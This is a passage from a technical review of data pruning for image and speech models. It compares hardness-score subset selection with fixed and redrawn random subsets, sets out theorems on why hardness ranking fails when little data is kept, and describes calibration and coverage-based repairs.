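Random selection catches up with hardness scores after less pruning on harder datasets. In the results of Xu and colleagues, EL2N matches random selection on CIFAR-10 when 30% of the data is kept. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, EL2N matches random selection at 60% kept and is 5.6 percentage points behind at 50%. At 30% kept, its accuracy is 35.0%, compared with 66.3% for random selection. On ImageNet, EL2N is half a point ahead at 70% kept, 1.5 points behind at 50%, and 7.2 points behind at 30%.

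Xu and colleagues' method beats random selection everywhere in their tables. Overfitted probes give more than 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures an entropy close to zero, and they rank pictures very differently from one random seed to the next. To fix this, Xu and colleagues split the pool into four parts, train a probe on each, and score every picture only with probes that never trained on it. On CIFAR-100, this raised the correlation between two seeds' rankings from 0.43 to 0.92. They then train another network on the pictures chosen so far and use it to pick the last batch, equal to 10% of the pool.

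On ImageNet, this gives 73.55% accuracy with 70% of the data kept, against 72.16% for random selection and 73.61% for the full dataset. With 30% kept, the lead over random selection shrinks to 0.26 points (70.26% against 70.00%). Scoring also takes a lot of compute. If four probes each train on a quarter of the data for as many epochs as the final model, together they use as much compute as one run on the full dataset, and the second selection stage adds more.

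*Adaptive Dataset Quantization* (2025) goes down to much smaller shares of ImageNet:

| Method | 50% kept | 25% kept | 12.5% kept | 6.25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.3% | 63.3% | 53.3% | 50.3% |
| Entropy | 70.8% | 58.3% | 42.0% | 31.0% |
| EL2N | 67.2% | 40.9% | 16.0% | 11.7% |
| AUM | 66.6% | 31.2% | 13.1% | 8.9% |

At 6.25%, random selection beats every other entry in the paper's table, including methods that spread their choices across the data and the quantization method that gives the paper its title (49.7% accuracy). This result is somewhat suspect, because halving the data from 25% to 12.5% raises random selection's error by ten points, but halving it again adds only three. If the second halving had multiplied the error by the same factor as the first, as a power law implies, random selection's accuracy would be about 41%, and the quantization method and the better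 selection methods would have won. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results flatten in the same way, so the 6.25% column may come from a different training recipe. The collapse of EL2N and AUM doesn't depend on that column, because both also trail random selection by more than 37 points at 12.5%.

Freese and Theunissen noticed that earlier studies had never pruned close to 100% of the data while comparing against a baseline, so they tested that range. Using a different network, VGG-16, they found that random selection beat both forgetting and EL2N at the smallest subset sizes. At those sizes, keeping the images ranked least useful also beat keeping those ranked most useful, but still lost to random selection.

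### Who ran the baselines

A score's measured advantage over a random subset also varies between studies. Guo and colleagues, in DeepCore, and Xu and colleagues both tested forgetting on half of CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Random subsets reached about 93.3% accuracy in both studies, but forgetting reached 94.1% in DeepCore and 95.3% in Xu and colleagues' newer study. The reason may be DeepCore's short probe training, which gives a less complete record of forgetting. A fuller record could help when most of the data is kept, even though it hurts when little is kept.

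The discrepancy is larger for GraNd. DeepCore reports 52.7% accuracy when 10% of the data is kept, 23 points behind random selection. *Repeated Random Sampling for Minimizing the Time-to-Accuracy of Learning*, by Okanovic, Waleffe and colleagues, reports 75.4% for GraNd at the same share, only three points behind random. Its table combines results from earlier studies, and many cells are identical to DeepCore's, but others, including this one, differ.

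Some tables omit random selection, including one in *Multimodal-Guided Dynamic Dataset Pruning for Robust and Efficient Data-Centric Learning* (2025) that reports ImageNet accuracy for a ResNet-50 with 60% of the data kept. Some of its numbers come from a 2023 paper by Qin and colleagues. Forgetting reaches 72.5%, EL2N 72.3% and GraNd 71.0%, against 76.4% for the whole dataset. The top-1 exponent that Hestness and colleagues measured on ImageNet (0.309) would put a random 60% at about 72.4%. By that rough estimate, forgetting and EL2N are no better than random, and GraNd is worse.

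Nagaraj and colleagues took more care on this point. They ran every competing method themselves, using DeepCore's code where it existed and the original code otherwise. All methods used the same data splits, network and five seeds. The two strongest competitors, DUAL and D²-Pruning, which combines difficulty with variety, got worse at very small subset sizes.

### Drawing a new random subset every epoch

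In all of these comparisons, the random subset is fixed before training. Okanovic and colleagues studied the alternative, redrawn random subsets, under the name Repeated Sampling of Random Subsets, or RS2. It works like this:

1. Choose a fraction r and the number of epochs, X, that a full training run would use.
2. At the start of each epoch, draw a random fraction r of the pool.
3. Train on that subset for one epoch in the ordinary way.
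4. Discard the subset, draw a new one, and continue until X epochs are complete.

There are two versions. In one, every picture is eligible again in each epoch. Cui, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Random Sampling*, a study from IBM of this same version, give the share of the pool that the network should have seen after K epochs:

share seen = 1 − (1 − r)^K

With r = 10%, this is 65% after 10 epochs and 96% after 30. With r = 1%, it is 87% after 200 epochs.

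In the other version, a picture that the network has already seen is not eligible again until all the others have had a turn. This turns out to be ordinary training under another name. Shuffle the pool and cut it into ten equal parts. Training on one part per "epoch" for ten epochs is exactly one normal epoch on the whole pool. Running for 200 epochs at r = 10% is therefore the same as training on everything for 20 epochs:

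number of full passes over the pool = r × X

Only the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, has to change. Standard recipes start it high and lower it to almost zero by the last step, and the weights need these small final steps to converge. Okanovic and colleagues used cosine annealing, in which the rate follows half a cosine wave downwards. If a 200-epoch run stops after 20 epochs, the rate has fallen by only about 2%. RS2 compresses the schedule so that the rate reaches its minimum at the last step of the shortened run.

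On CIFAR-10 at r = 10%, stopping early with the original schedule gave 83.9% accuracy, and compressing the schedule raised it to 91.7%. The version that allows repeats in each epoch reached 89.7%. A fixed random tenth gave 78.4% in the same paper.

The results on ImageNet, again with a ResNet-18, were striking:

| Method | 0.1% per epoch | 1% per epoch | 5% per epoch | 10% per epoch | 30% per epoch |
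|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random subset | 0.8% | 8.9% | 40.1% | 52.1% | 64.1% |
| Best fixed subset by any method | 1.3% | 18.1% | 47.6% | 55.1% | 64.1% |
| RS2, best version | 0.2% | 47.0% | 63.2% | 66.0% | 68.2% |

Training on the full dataset reached 69.5% accuracy. At r = 10%, RS2 was 3.5 points below that and 11 points above the best competing method. At r = 1%, RS2 reached 47%, compared with 18% for the best competing method.

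The number of passes over the data helps explain the result at 1%. RS2 trains the network on every ImageNet picture about twice, while a fixed 1% subset trains it on the same 13 pictures per class two hundred times each. However well a score chooses those 13, they can't replace the other 1,270 or so in the class.

RS2 loses only at 0.1%, where the whole run covers at most a fifth of the pool. Okanovic and colleagues suggest that the one or two images per class in each epoch vary too much for the network to learn from them. No method exceeds 1.3% accuracy there, so the difference matters little in practice.

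RS2 is also more accurate than fixed subsets when some labels are wrong. Okanovic and colleagues gave 30% of CIFAR-10 pictures a wrong label and trained at r = 10%. RS2 reached 74.4% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for a fixed random subset and 49.4% for GraNd, the best of the fixed subsets chosen by a score. A network trained on a fixed subset sees the same 5,000 pictures 200 times, so it can easily memorise their wrong labels. With RS2 it sees each picture only about 20 times, which probably explains much of the difference.

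RS2 without repeats also provably converges at the same rate per gradient step as training on the full dataset. The bound on how far the network is from a stationary point depends on the total number of steps, r × T × X, where r is the fraction of the data used in each epoch, T is the number of batches in a full epoch, and X is the number of epochs. Cutting r loosens the bound only because it reduces the number of steps.

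### Does a score add anything to redrawing?

Since redrawing helps random selection so much, it might help the scores as well. Okanovic and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 in two ways. The first draws images in each epoch with probability proportional to their scores. The second recomputes the scores after every epoch with the current network and keeps the highest-scoring images. The table shows both for GraNd.

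| Method | r = 5% | r = 10% | r = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, fixed | 64.5% | 78.4% | 91.0% |
| GraNd, fixed | 39.8% | 75.4% | 92.4% |
| GraNd, redrawn by probability | 86.2% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| GraNd, recomputed, top of ranking kept | 15.5% | 24.1% | 75.2% |
| RS2 without repeats | 87.1% | 91.7% | 94.3% |

At r = 30%, drawing by score matches RS2. Versions based on entropy, the margin score and CRAIG do too, with accuracies from 94.3% to 94.4%. At 5% and 10%, RS2 beats all of them, although several come within a point or two. Redrawing explains most of the improvement. It raises GraNd's accuracy by 15 points at r = 10%, and the score then adds nothing beyond random drawing.

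Recomputing the ranking and keeping its top is much worse than either, even though it uses the latest information about the network. The training data then consists entirely of the pictures that currently rank as hardest, and easy pictures return only after the network has forgotten them. Randomness in the draw seems to matter as well as variety over time.

Other ImageNet results also favour changing the subset during training. In the 2025 table without a random baseline, the three methods that update the subset reach 75.8%, 76.5% and 76.8% at a 60% selection ratio, close to the 76.4% from training on the whole dataset. No method with a fixed subset exceeds 73.1%. The table also leaves out RS2, so it can't show whether these methods do better than redrawing the subset at random.

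The benefit of redrawing is smaller in short runs. Cui and colleagues trained a speech recogniser for 20 epochs on 56,300 hours of recorded English. With a tenth of the data per epoch, the average word error rate was 18.4% for a fixed random subset and 17.9% for a redrawn one, compared with 16.5% for full training. With 5%, redrawing lowered the error rate by barely a tenth of a point. A fixed subset is repeated only 20 times, so its examples have less time to lose their value. At 5% per epoch, the redrawn subsets add up to only one pass over the data.

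### Time to a given accuracy

Counting the time spent on scoring changes the comparison. Nagaraj and colleagues give formulas for the total compute of sixteen methods, and almost all include a term that grows with the size of the pool and doesn't shrink when more data is pruned.

Okanovic and colleagues measured the scoring time on ImageNet. The fastest method they compared with RS2 spent about 250 minutes on scoring before its main training began. Training takes about 400 minutes at r = 10% and 40 minutes at r = 1%. At r = 1%, that method therefore takes about 290 minutes in total, while RS2 takes about 40 and reaches a far higher accuracy. They calculated these times from the fastest batch they saw, rather than timing whole runs, to reduce noise from other users of their computing cluster.

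Slower scores do much worse. To reach 20% accuracy at r = 10%, RS2 took about 19 minutes, the forgetting score took 276 minutes, and graph cut took 84 hours. A full training run on all of ImageNet would take roughly 67 hours at the same speed.

The table gives the shortest time each method needed, at any keep fraction, to reach a target accuracy on CIFAR-10, including scoring time. Full training takes about 4,500 seconds.

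| Method | Time to 90% | Time to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| RS2 without repeats | 566 s | 2,153 s |
| Best fixed subset from a quick score | 1,327 s | 2,900 s |
| Fixed random subset | 1,462 s | 3,582 s |
| Best active-learning method | 7,740 s | 48,326 s |

In this table, score-based selection has an advantage over a fixed random subset, even when scoring time is included. The advantage is largest at the 95% target, which entropy reaches with 60% of the data, while random selection needs 90%. RS2 is faster than both.

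The methods in the last row build the subset in rounds, training a new network each time to decide what to add. Of the fixed subsets compared, theirs give the highest accuracy. With 10% of the data kept, they reach 85.0%, against 78.4% for random selection. But selecting half of CIFAR-10 this way takes about 33,000 seconds, seven times as long as training on the full dataset.

By the same timings, two of DeepCore's best results, GraNd's and graph cut's, are worse than training on more data in the same time. GraNd takes about 2,390 seconds to score the pool, and training on half of it takes about 2,250 more. That is longer than a full training run, which reaches 95.6% accuracy, compared with GraNd's 94.6%. Graph cut narrowly beats random selection at 10% kept, but it takes about 730 seconds to select the subset and 450 to train on it, enough time to train on a random quarter of the pool. A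 random fifth already reaches 87.1%, compared with 76.6% for graph cut. Entropy scores the pool in about 240 seconds, so keeping half takes as long as training on a random 55%. Entropy still does better, with 94.4% compared with the 93.3% to 94.0% that the random set should reach.

GradMatch, which reselects its subset during training to match the full gradient, was slower than random redrawing and no more accurate on the 56,300-hour speech dataset. One round of selection took Cui and colleagues about 23 hours, longer than the 21.3 hours needed for an epoch on the full dataset. Both methods started with one full epoch and then trained on a tenth of the data per epoch. GradMatch, reselecting every ten epochs, reached a word error rate of 17.9% after 193 hours, while random redrawing reached 17.6% after 60 hours. About 75 hours of GradMatch's time came from having to load every part of the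 dataset from storage each epoch. Without that, it would still have taken about twice as long as random redrawing.

On CIFAR-10, Cui and colleagues found that GradMatch and random redrawing both reached 92.1% accuracy with 10% of the data when GradMatch reselected its subset every epoch. Random redrawing took 0.06 hours, while GradMatch took 1.55 hours, more than twice the 0.60 hours of full training.

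### Labels and storage

Although data pruning aims to make datasets smaller, RS2 wins by saving only gradient steps, not labels or storage. The speech dataset of Cui and colleagues takes up 2.4 terabytes. A fixed tenth would take up 240 gigabytes, but RS2 needs access to all 2.4 terabytes because it keeps redrawing its random subset.

Okanovic and colleagues acknowledge that RS2 is likely to be a weak baseline when the aim is to spend less on labelling, and they refer readers to active learning for that case. Most rival scores also need a fully labelled pool, so their remaining advantage over RS2 is that they keep fewer examples.

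For a team that wants a smaller dataset to pass on, the right comparison is still a fixed random subset. Scores beat it on CIFAR-10 down to about 30% of the data kept, and on ImageNet down to perhaps 60%. For a team that already has the labelled pool and wants a trained model sooner, the comparison is ordinary training for fewer epochs with a learning rate that falls faster, which is harder to beat. At r = 30% on CIFAR-10, the best scores only matched it, and computing them required training a probe first.

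## Why do hardness-ranked subsets fail when little is kept?

Ayed and Hayou argue that hardness-ranked subsets fail when little is kept because a small slice from the top of a ranking is a distorted sample of the pool. A model trained on a small dataset usually improves with more examples because they add information, but here a larger pool only yields a larger slice with the same distortion. As the slice grows, the model fits the wrong data more precisely.

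### How ranking changes the data

As the pool grows, the cut-off point in the ranking settles at a value q that depends only on the score and the keep fraction r. From then on the pruner in effect applies one fixed rule to every example: keep it if its score is at least q, and discard it otherwise. Ayed and Hayou prove that the kept set then follows this distribution:

probability of z in the kept set = (probability of z in the pool) ÷ r if score(z) ≥ q, and 0 otherwise

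(They give the most important examples the lowest scores, so their inequality is reversed.) Training never includes examples from the discarded region, however large the pool is, and that region grows as r shrinks.

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) treats pruning as a form of selection bias, in which the mix of inputs differs between training and use. Many scores also change which labels appear with a given kind of input. EL2N and GraNd depend on the label, so two near-identical pictures with different labels get different scores. If the cut-off falls between them, the kept set contains that kind of picture with only one of its labels.

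The class imbalance that hardness scores create can also hurt some classes much more than the average accuracy suggests. In the experiments in *DRoP* (2024), score-based methods reached their best worst-class accuracy when they kept 80–90% of the data. On TinyImageNet, random pruning that kept more of the difficult classes continued to reduce the imbalance until only 30–40% of the data remained.

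### Consistent and valid pruning

Let L(w) be the average loss, over all possible examples, of a model with weights w. Let L_kept(w) be the same model's average loss on a kept set chosen from a pool of n examples, and let w_n be the weights that minimise it. Ayed and Hayou define two properties at a given keep fraction:

- consistent: L_kept(w) → L(w) as n → ∞, for every w
- valid: L(w_n) − min L(w) → 0 as n → ∞

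Both limits must hold with probability one. Given enough data, a consistent method measures every model's loss correctly, whereas a valid method only has to end up with a best possible model. Every consistent method is valid because identical loss curves have the same lowest points. A valid method may not be consistent, since different curves can share a lowest point.

Random pruning is consistent, and therefore valid, because the loss on a random kept set converges to the true loss. An invalid method leaves some avoidable loss however large the pool is, so random pruning must outperform it once the pool is large enough.

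Consistency is useful in itself because a developer who compares several network designs on a kept set can use the losses measured there as estimates of the true losses only if the pruning was consistent.

### A classifier that learns the labels backwards

Ayed and Hayou illustrate the problem with logistic regression on data whose labels are partly random. In one dimension, the input x is uniform between −2.5 and 2.5, and the label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The model is 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), with a single weight w between −10 and 10. The true weight is 1.

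The scores come from the true model, so the ranking contains no probe error. An example's score is the gap between its label and the predicted probability of label 1. At x = 2, where label 1 has a probability of 88%, a point with label 1 scores 0.12 and a point with label 0 scores 0.88. At every x, the likely label scores below 0.5 and the unlikely label scores above it, so every point with the unlikely label ranks as harder than every point with the likely one.

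About 24.6% of the points in the pool have the unlikely label. The hardest 20% all come from this group, so every kept point above x = 0.24 has label 0, every kept point below −0.24 has label 1, and no points in between are kept. The model fits these reversed labels best when its weight goes all the way to −10. It then predicts the unlikely label everywhere and is wrong 75.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

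For a very large pool, the set-up gives these results:

| Keep fraction | Points kept | Learned weight | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | All | 1 | 24.6% |
| 70% | All unlikely labels, and likely labels for x between −1.65 and 1.65 | 0.52 | 24.6% |
| 50% | All unlikely labels, and likely labels for x between −1.02 and 1.02 | −0.42 | 75.4% |
| 20% | Only unlikely labels, for x outside −0.24 to 0.24 | −10 | 75.4% |

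The weight changes sign at about 57% kept. At 70% it is too small, so the predicted probabilities are too close to 50%, but its sign is right and the error rate doesn't increase. Balancing the classes wouldn't help at 20%, because the kept set already has equal numbers of both labels.

In the perceptron theory, a perfect ranking works because the teacher always gives the same input the same label, so even the hardest examples are labeled correctly. When the label for an input is partly random, the examples ranked hardest are mostly ones whose labels are unlikely for their inputs.

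Least confidence ignores labels, so it also behaves differently here. It would keep the 20% of points nearest zero, from −0.5 to 0.5. Labels in that range still follow the true probabilities, so the model learns a weight of 1. The method is valid in this case, though not consistent. It is also inefficient, because points near zero give little information about how steeply the probability rises. It would need to keep about twelve times as many points as random selection to estimate the weight equally well.

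### What the theorems prove

Ayed and Hayou's first theorem covers any two-class problem and any score-based method whose score varies smoothly. If the family of models can approximate every continuous function, as neural networks of growing size can, the method is not consistent for some models in the family.

The proof for label-free scores is by contradiction. Suppose the method is consistent, and take two models, A with a true loss of 0.3 and B with a true loss of 0.8. A rich family contains a model C that nearly copies A in the kept region and B everywhere else. With r = 0.2, C has a loss of 0.3 on the kept set, but its true loss is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70. This mismatch contradicts the assumption that the method is consistent.

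The second theorem is stronger but applies only to scores that depend on the label. It assumes that some input can occur with either label, and that the loss, such as cross-entropy, has a best prediction that rises with the probability of label 1. Under these conditions, the method is not valid for large enough models. Near that input, the kept set contains only one of the two labels, so a flexible model learns to predict that label with certainty although both occur. The theorem is stated for every keep fraction below some threshold, but the proof in the appendix covers only a fraction whose cut-off falls between the scores of the two labels.

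The third theorem drops the need for rich models and extends to many classes and to numerical predictions. For any smooth score, it shows that some data distribution makes the method invalid when r is small. The proof builds such a distribution:

1. Find two examples, z₁ and z₂, that no single choice of weights fits as well as possible. Call the one that the score ranks higher z₁.
2. Place a fraction of about r of the data very close to z₁ and nearly all the rest very close to z₂.
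3. Prune. The pruner keeps the top fraction r, which is almost exactly the cluster around z₁.
4. Train. The model fits z₁, and its loss near z₂ exceeds the best achievable loss there by at least some amount Δ.

If M is the largest possible loss, the avoidable loss is at least Δ(1 − 2r) − 2rM, which is positive whenever r < Δ / (2(M + Δ)). With M = 4Δ, for example, the method fails at any keep fraction below 10%. Random pruning would sample both clusters in their true proportions.

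The constructed data depends on r, so the theorem doesn't give a single dataset that is bad for all small keep fractions. It also doesn't show that real datasets look like this. Still, the construction has a familiar structure, with many typical examples that score low and a small atypical group that scores high.

### Tests on synthetic data

With 20 inputs and a million examples, Ayed and Hayou found that heavy pruning by GraNd left a performance gap that did not close as the data grew, which is what the one-input example predicts.

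They then trained a small neural network on three artificial tasks, each with 1,000 inputs and a million training examples. In the linear task, the label depends on which side of a random flat boundary the input lies on. In the nonlinear task, a small random network sets the label. In the noisy task, the label is the sign of the sine of a weighted sum plus random noise. They kept 10%, 20%, 40%, 80% or 100% of the pool, chosen either at random or by GraNd.

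With random pruning, the error depended only on the number of examples kept. GraNd beat the power law on the linear task once there was enough data. On the other two tasks it did poorly under heavy pruning, and when it kept 20% of the data or less, the error did not converge to its minimum. Ayed and Hayou attribute this to new, bad minima that appear in the loss as the fraction of data kept falls.

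The linear result is an exception to their general claim that score-based pruning can't beat the power law. It is also the task closest to the perceptron theory, with a flat boundary and certain labels. The labels in the nonlinear task are also certain, so a curved boundary can be enough to cause failure without random labels.

### Tests on images

Ayed and Hayou tested pruning on real images, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. They ranked examples by GraNd, entropy or DeepFool after 1 or 5 epochs of training and averaged the results over three runs. When they kept less than about 30% of the data, all three scores did consistently worse than random pruning, although DeepFool came close with scores from epoch 1.

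Their code builds on DeepCore, in which *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* found nine bugs. Three of these change accuracy, but they affect herding, graph cut and methods that weight their examples, so they don't explain the failure of the three scores. (The graph-cut bug does cast doubt on DeepCore's graph-cut results.)

Scores from such early epochs might simply be poor. The same 2026 benchmark tested this on CIFAR-10 by averaging EL2N over ten networks, trained for 1, 10 or 20 epochs, and keeping the hardest images in each class:

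| Selection | 5% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| EL2N, epoch 1 | 14.1% | 28.8% |
| EL2N, epoch 10 | 25.1% | 38.2% |
| EL2N, epoch 20 | 32.1% | 46.4% |
| Random | 62.0% | 72.8% |

Scoring examples later in training helps, but the best EL2N subsets still trail random ones by 26 to 30 points. Balancing the classes didn't prevent the collapse either. On a four-class set of retinal scans, training on a random 5% came within a point of near-perfect accuracy, while EL2N reached 27.7%, little better than guessing.

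The benchmark measured how far each selected ImageNet image lies from the average of its class, using embeddings from a separate pretrained network. Selecting by hardness score kept many images from the edges of each class and few typical ones. With 5% of the data kept, 48% of EL2N's choices were among the most distant fifth of their class, compared with 20% in a representative sample.

That would explain why very small subsets improve when the pruner discards the hardest images first. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* (2026) found that with 10 images per class, cutting a large share of the hardest images, such as 90%, tended to work best. With 50 images per class, a more moderate cut worked best.

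### Lost coverage

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, attribute the collapse to poor coverage. Easy images tend to lie in dense regions of the feature space. Ranking by hardness removes them first, so heavy pruning can leave these regions empty, even though most test images fall there.

They measure coverage as the average distance from a test image to its nearest kept image, using features from a network trained on the full dataset. A smaller number means better coverage. On CIFAR-10 they got these distances:

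| Method | 70% kept | 50% kept | 30% kept | 20% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.496 | 0.509 | 0.532 | 0.552 | 0.589 |
| Forgetting events | 0.492 | 0.511 | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.631 |
| AUM | 0.496 | 0.518 | 0.558 | 0.586 | 0.646 |

Forgetting, AUM and random selection cover the data about equally well when they keep half or more of it. With 10% kept, forgetting and AUM both leave larger gaps than random selection, and accuracy is 34.0% for forgetting, 28.1% for AUM and 79.0% for random selection.

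Zheng and colleagues also prove that, for smooth losses and a model that fits its kept set perfectly, good coverage limits the loss on the rest of the pool. But distance alone can't account for a drop of 45 points. Halving a random subset from 20% to 10% raises the distance by 0.037, almost as much as the 0.042 gap between the forgetting and random subsets at 10%, but it lowered accuracy by only about 11 points in DeepCore's results.

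Measuring coverage by the distance between inputs ignores their labels. In the one-dimensional example, the kept points cover the whole range except for a narrow gap around zero, but each has the unlikely label for its input. Hardness ranking can lose whole regions of inputs, and it can also lose the usual label within a region that it keeps.

### What the theorems leave out

The theorems of Ayed and Hayou apply to a pool that grows without limit while the model stays the same size. They don't give the kept-set size at which random pruning overtakes score-based pruning. Suppose random pruning leaves 10 points of avoidable error with 10,000 kept examples, and this error falls as a power law with exponent 0.5. A score with a permanent gap of 2 points could stay ahead until the kept set reached 250,000 examples. The theorems also don't cover kept sets that stay tiny as the pool grows.

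The first two theorems hold only for large enough models, and Ayed and Hayou acknowledge that the required size may be unrealistic. They rely on the CIFAR results to show that ordinary networks have the problem too.

The proofs also require the score to be a fixed, continuous function of the example, without large groups of ties. Forgetting counts have many ties at zero, so the theorems don't strictly apply to them. Pruners that keep the highest-scoring examples in each class use a separate cut-off for each class, but they still keep the same region however large the pool is, so the argument should carry over.

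The second theorem does not apply to **label-free scores**, because they leave the label probabilities in the kept region unchanged. These scores can still fail in the discarded region, where the kept set does not constrain the model. How much this matters depends on the model. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) illustrates that a model of the right form can extend correctly into regions where it has no data, while a model of the wrong form generalises poorly.

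The theorems also exclude models that grow with the data, for which the averaging argument behind the proofs fails. This is a serious gap because modern networks often have more weights than training examples.

In *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022) study logistic regression with far more input dimensions than labelled examples. They prove that choosing the examples nearest the decision boundary gives a higher error than choosing at random. This holds even if every label is correct, the score ignores labels, and the pruner knows the true boundary.

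A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each example has 1,000 inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, and only the sign of the first determines the label. A simple classifier flips the sign of every example with a negative label and averages the results. With 100 random examples, the average of the first input is about 0.80, while chance fluctuations in the other 999 form a vector of length about 3.2. The classifier points 76° away from the correct direction and has an error of 42%. If the pruner instead keeps 100 examples within 0.1 of the boundary, the average of the first input falls to about 0.05 while the fluctuations stay the same size, so the error rises to 49.5%, nearly the same as guessing.

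Țifrea and colleagues found the same weakness on real datasets from finance, chemistry and medicine, though with many labelled examples, selecting examples near the boundary worked better than selecting at random.

An inconsistent method can also work better at practical dataset sizes. *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision* (Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon, 2023) compares two ways of favouring uncertain examples without using their labels. One weights the kept examples to cancel the selection bias, and the other leaves the bias in. The paper shows that the unbiased version can be far less accurate. With a small model and plenty of data, the error is lower when the loss curves more sharply around its minimum. Biased selection can increase this curvature, while unbiased selection leaves it unchanged.

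In one test on about 34,000 images, training on a well-chosen subset of about 40% or more gave an error close to that of the full sample, and sometimes lower. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) also finds that the bias from selecting data can help large networks trained on little data.

Unlike the usual ranking, the selection rule of Kolossov and colleagues gives each example a probability of being kept, so easier examples can still be selected. They warn that keeping only the hardest examples can fail badly even when favoring hard examples helps.

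## Does mixing hard examples with random or easy ones beat random?

Heavy pruning may fail because the kept set leaves out whole regions of the data. Putting some of the discarded examples back prevents the collapse in accuracy. It also beats random selection in many experiments, but the margin depends on the tuning and on how well the experimenters trained the random baseline.

### Adding random examples with large weights

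Ayed and Hayou call their repair exact calibration. It spends a share s of the budget on top-scored examples and the rest on random draws from what the ranking would have discarded:

1. Keep the top-scored s × r × n examples, where n is the size of the pool, and give each a weight of 1 in the training loss.
2. Keep each remaining example with probability p = (1 − s)r ÷ (1 − sr).
3. Give each of these random draws a weight of 1/p:

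weight = (1 − sr) ÷ ((1 − s)r)

From a pool of one million examples, with r = 0.2 and s = 0.9, the method keeps 180,000 by score and 20,000 at random. The random examples represent the 820,000 not chosen by score, so each gets a weight of 0.82 ÷ 0.02 = 41. With r = 0.1 and the same s, the weight is 0.91 ÷ 0.01 = 91.

An example outside the top group has a 1 in 41 chance of being kept and counts 41 times if it is, so its average contribution is 1, the same as without pruning. The weighted loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the true loss, and the method is consistent as long as some of the budget goes to random draws.

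Calibration is noisier than random pruning. A random 200,000 examples would include about 164,000 from the part of the pool that the 20,000 draws represent. With about an eighth as many examples, the estimate of the average loss on that part has a standard error about 2.9 times larger. Calibration beats random pruning only if the model learns enough from the scored examples to make up for the added noise.

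In Ayed and Hayou's 20-input logistic regression task, with s = 0.9 and scores from the true model, calibration closed the gap left by heavy GraNd pruning at every keep fraction, given enough data. On average, calibrated GraNd needed one-third to one-half as many examples as random pruning to reach the same error. But at a keep fraction of r = 10%, random pruning beat both versions of GraNd.

As in their one-input example, a smaller r removes the useful points near the boundary from the top group and leaves only points with the unlikely label. By a rough calculation, 8% of the pool in the 20-input task has the unlikely label. At r = 10% the scored group is 9% of the pool, so it consists almost entirely of these points. Ayed and Hayou suggest giving random draws a larger share when r is this small. An even split at r = 10% would also cut the weight from 91 to 19.

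Ayed and Hayou got a similar result on artificial neural-network tasks. Calibrated GraNd converged to the minimum error at every fraction of data kept, but they leave open whether calibration can beat the power law.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, calibration consistently improved GraNd, entropy and DeepFool when little data was kept. Some values of s also beat random pruning, though not always by a significant margin. The comparison favours calibration because it uses the best s for each keep fraction. Setting s = 0 is the same as random pruning, so the best of several settings should rarely lose to it, even if the score is useless. Ayed and Hayou acknowledge that the best s is hard to find, and they don't claim that the method reliably beats random pruning.

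### Sampling evenly across difficulty levels

Zheng and colleagues use no weights. Their coverage-centric selection works on top of any hardness score:

1. Discard a fixed share of the pool, starting with the hardest examples.
2. Divide the remaining range of scores into 50 bands of equal width.
3. Split the budget evenly between the bands and draw at random within each.
4. If a band has too few examples, keep all of them and share the unused budget among the other bands.

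The first step removes many wrongly labelled examples, which tend to look hard, and leaves more of the budget for dense regions. The even split still favours hard examples more than random selection does, because easy examples are concentrated in a few bands. The method doesn't correct for this bias, which avoids giving any single example a weight of 41. It also never shows the model the hardest examples.

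Zheng and colleagues tested the two ideas separately on CIFAR-10, using forgetting scores:

| Method | 70% kept | 50% kept | 30% kept | 20% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.3% | 93.4% | 90.9% | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Most forgotten examples | 95.4% | 95.3% | 90.6% | 62.7% | 34.0% |
| Even split across bands only | 95.2% | 95.1% | 90.8% | 81.8% | 59.4% |
| Discarding hard examples only | 91.5% | 88.5% | 85.6% | 81.0% | 80.6% |
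| Both | 95.4% | 95.0% | 93.0% | 90.9% | 85.7% |

With 10% kept, neither idea alone beats random selection by more than the variation between runs, but the combination leads by 6.7 points.

Coverage explains only part of this. With 10% of the images kept, the combined method reduces the average distance from a test image to the nearest kept image from 0.631 to 0.592, compared with 0.589 for random selection. The improved coverage can therefore explain the recovery from 34%, but not the lead over random selection, which covers the data slightly better.

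The choice of score hardly matters with coverage-centric selection. Training on the 10% of CIFAR-10 selected this way gave 85.7% accuracy with forgetting, 86.7% with EL2N and 86.1% with AUM, while none of these scores exceeded 34.0% on its own.

Giving every example some chance of selection is not enough to beat random selection. Zheng and colleagues also converted AUM into probabilities that favoured hard examples without excluding easy ones. With 10% of the data kept, this reached 77.7% accuracy, below random selection.

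The combined method also beat random selection on harder datasets. With 10% of the data kept and AUM as the score, it reached 55.0% on CIFAR-100, against 44.8% for random, and 57.4% on ImageNet, against 52.3%. With half of ImageNet kept, its lead was only 0.2 points. Each ImageNet figure comes from a single run.

These results required tuning that the rival methods did not get. For each dataset and keep fraction, Zheng and colleagues searched for the best share of hard examples to discard, in increments of ten percentage points. The best share ranged from zero when keeping half of CIFAR-10 to 50% when keeping a tenth of CIFAR-100. They trained every CIFAR model for 40,000 steps regardless of how much data they kept, so testing each share took as many steps as training on the full dataset.

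The best share may not carry over to other uses. Wu and colleagues, who prune data for distillation, found that the best share differed substantially between ordinary training and training with a large network as the teacher.

### Keeping the middle of the ranking

A simpler way to avoid both extremes is to keep examples of medium difficulty. Moderate coresets, proposed by Xia and colleagues in 2023, keep the examples whose distance from their class centre in feature space is close to the median. This discards both outliers and near-copies of the typical image.

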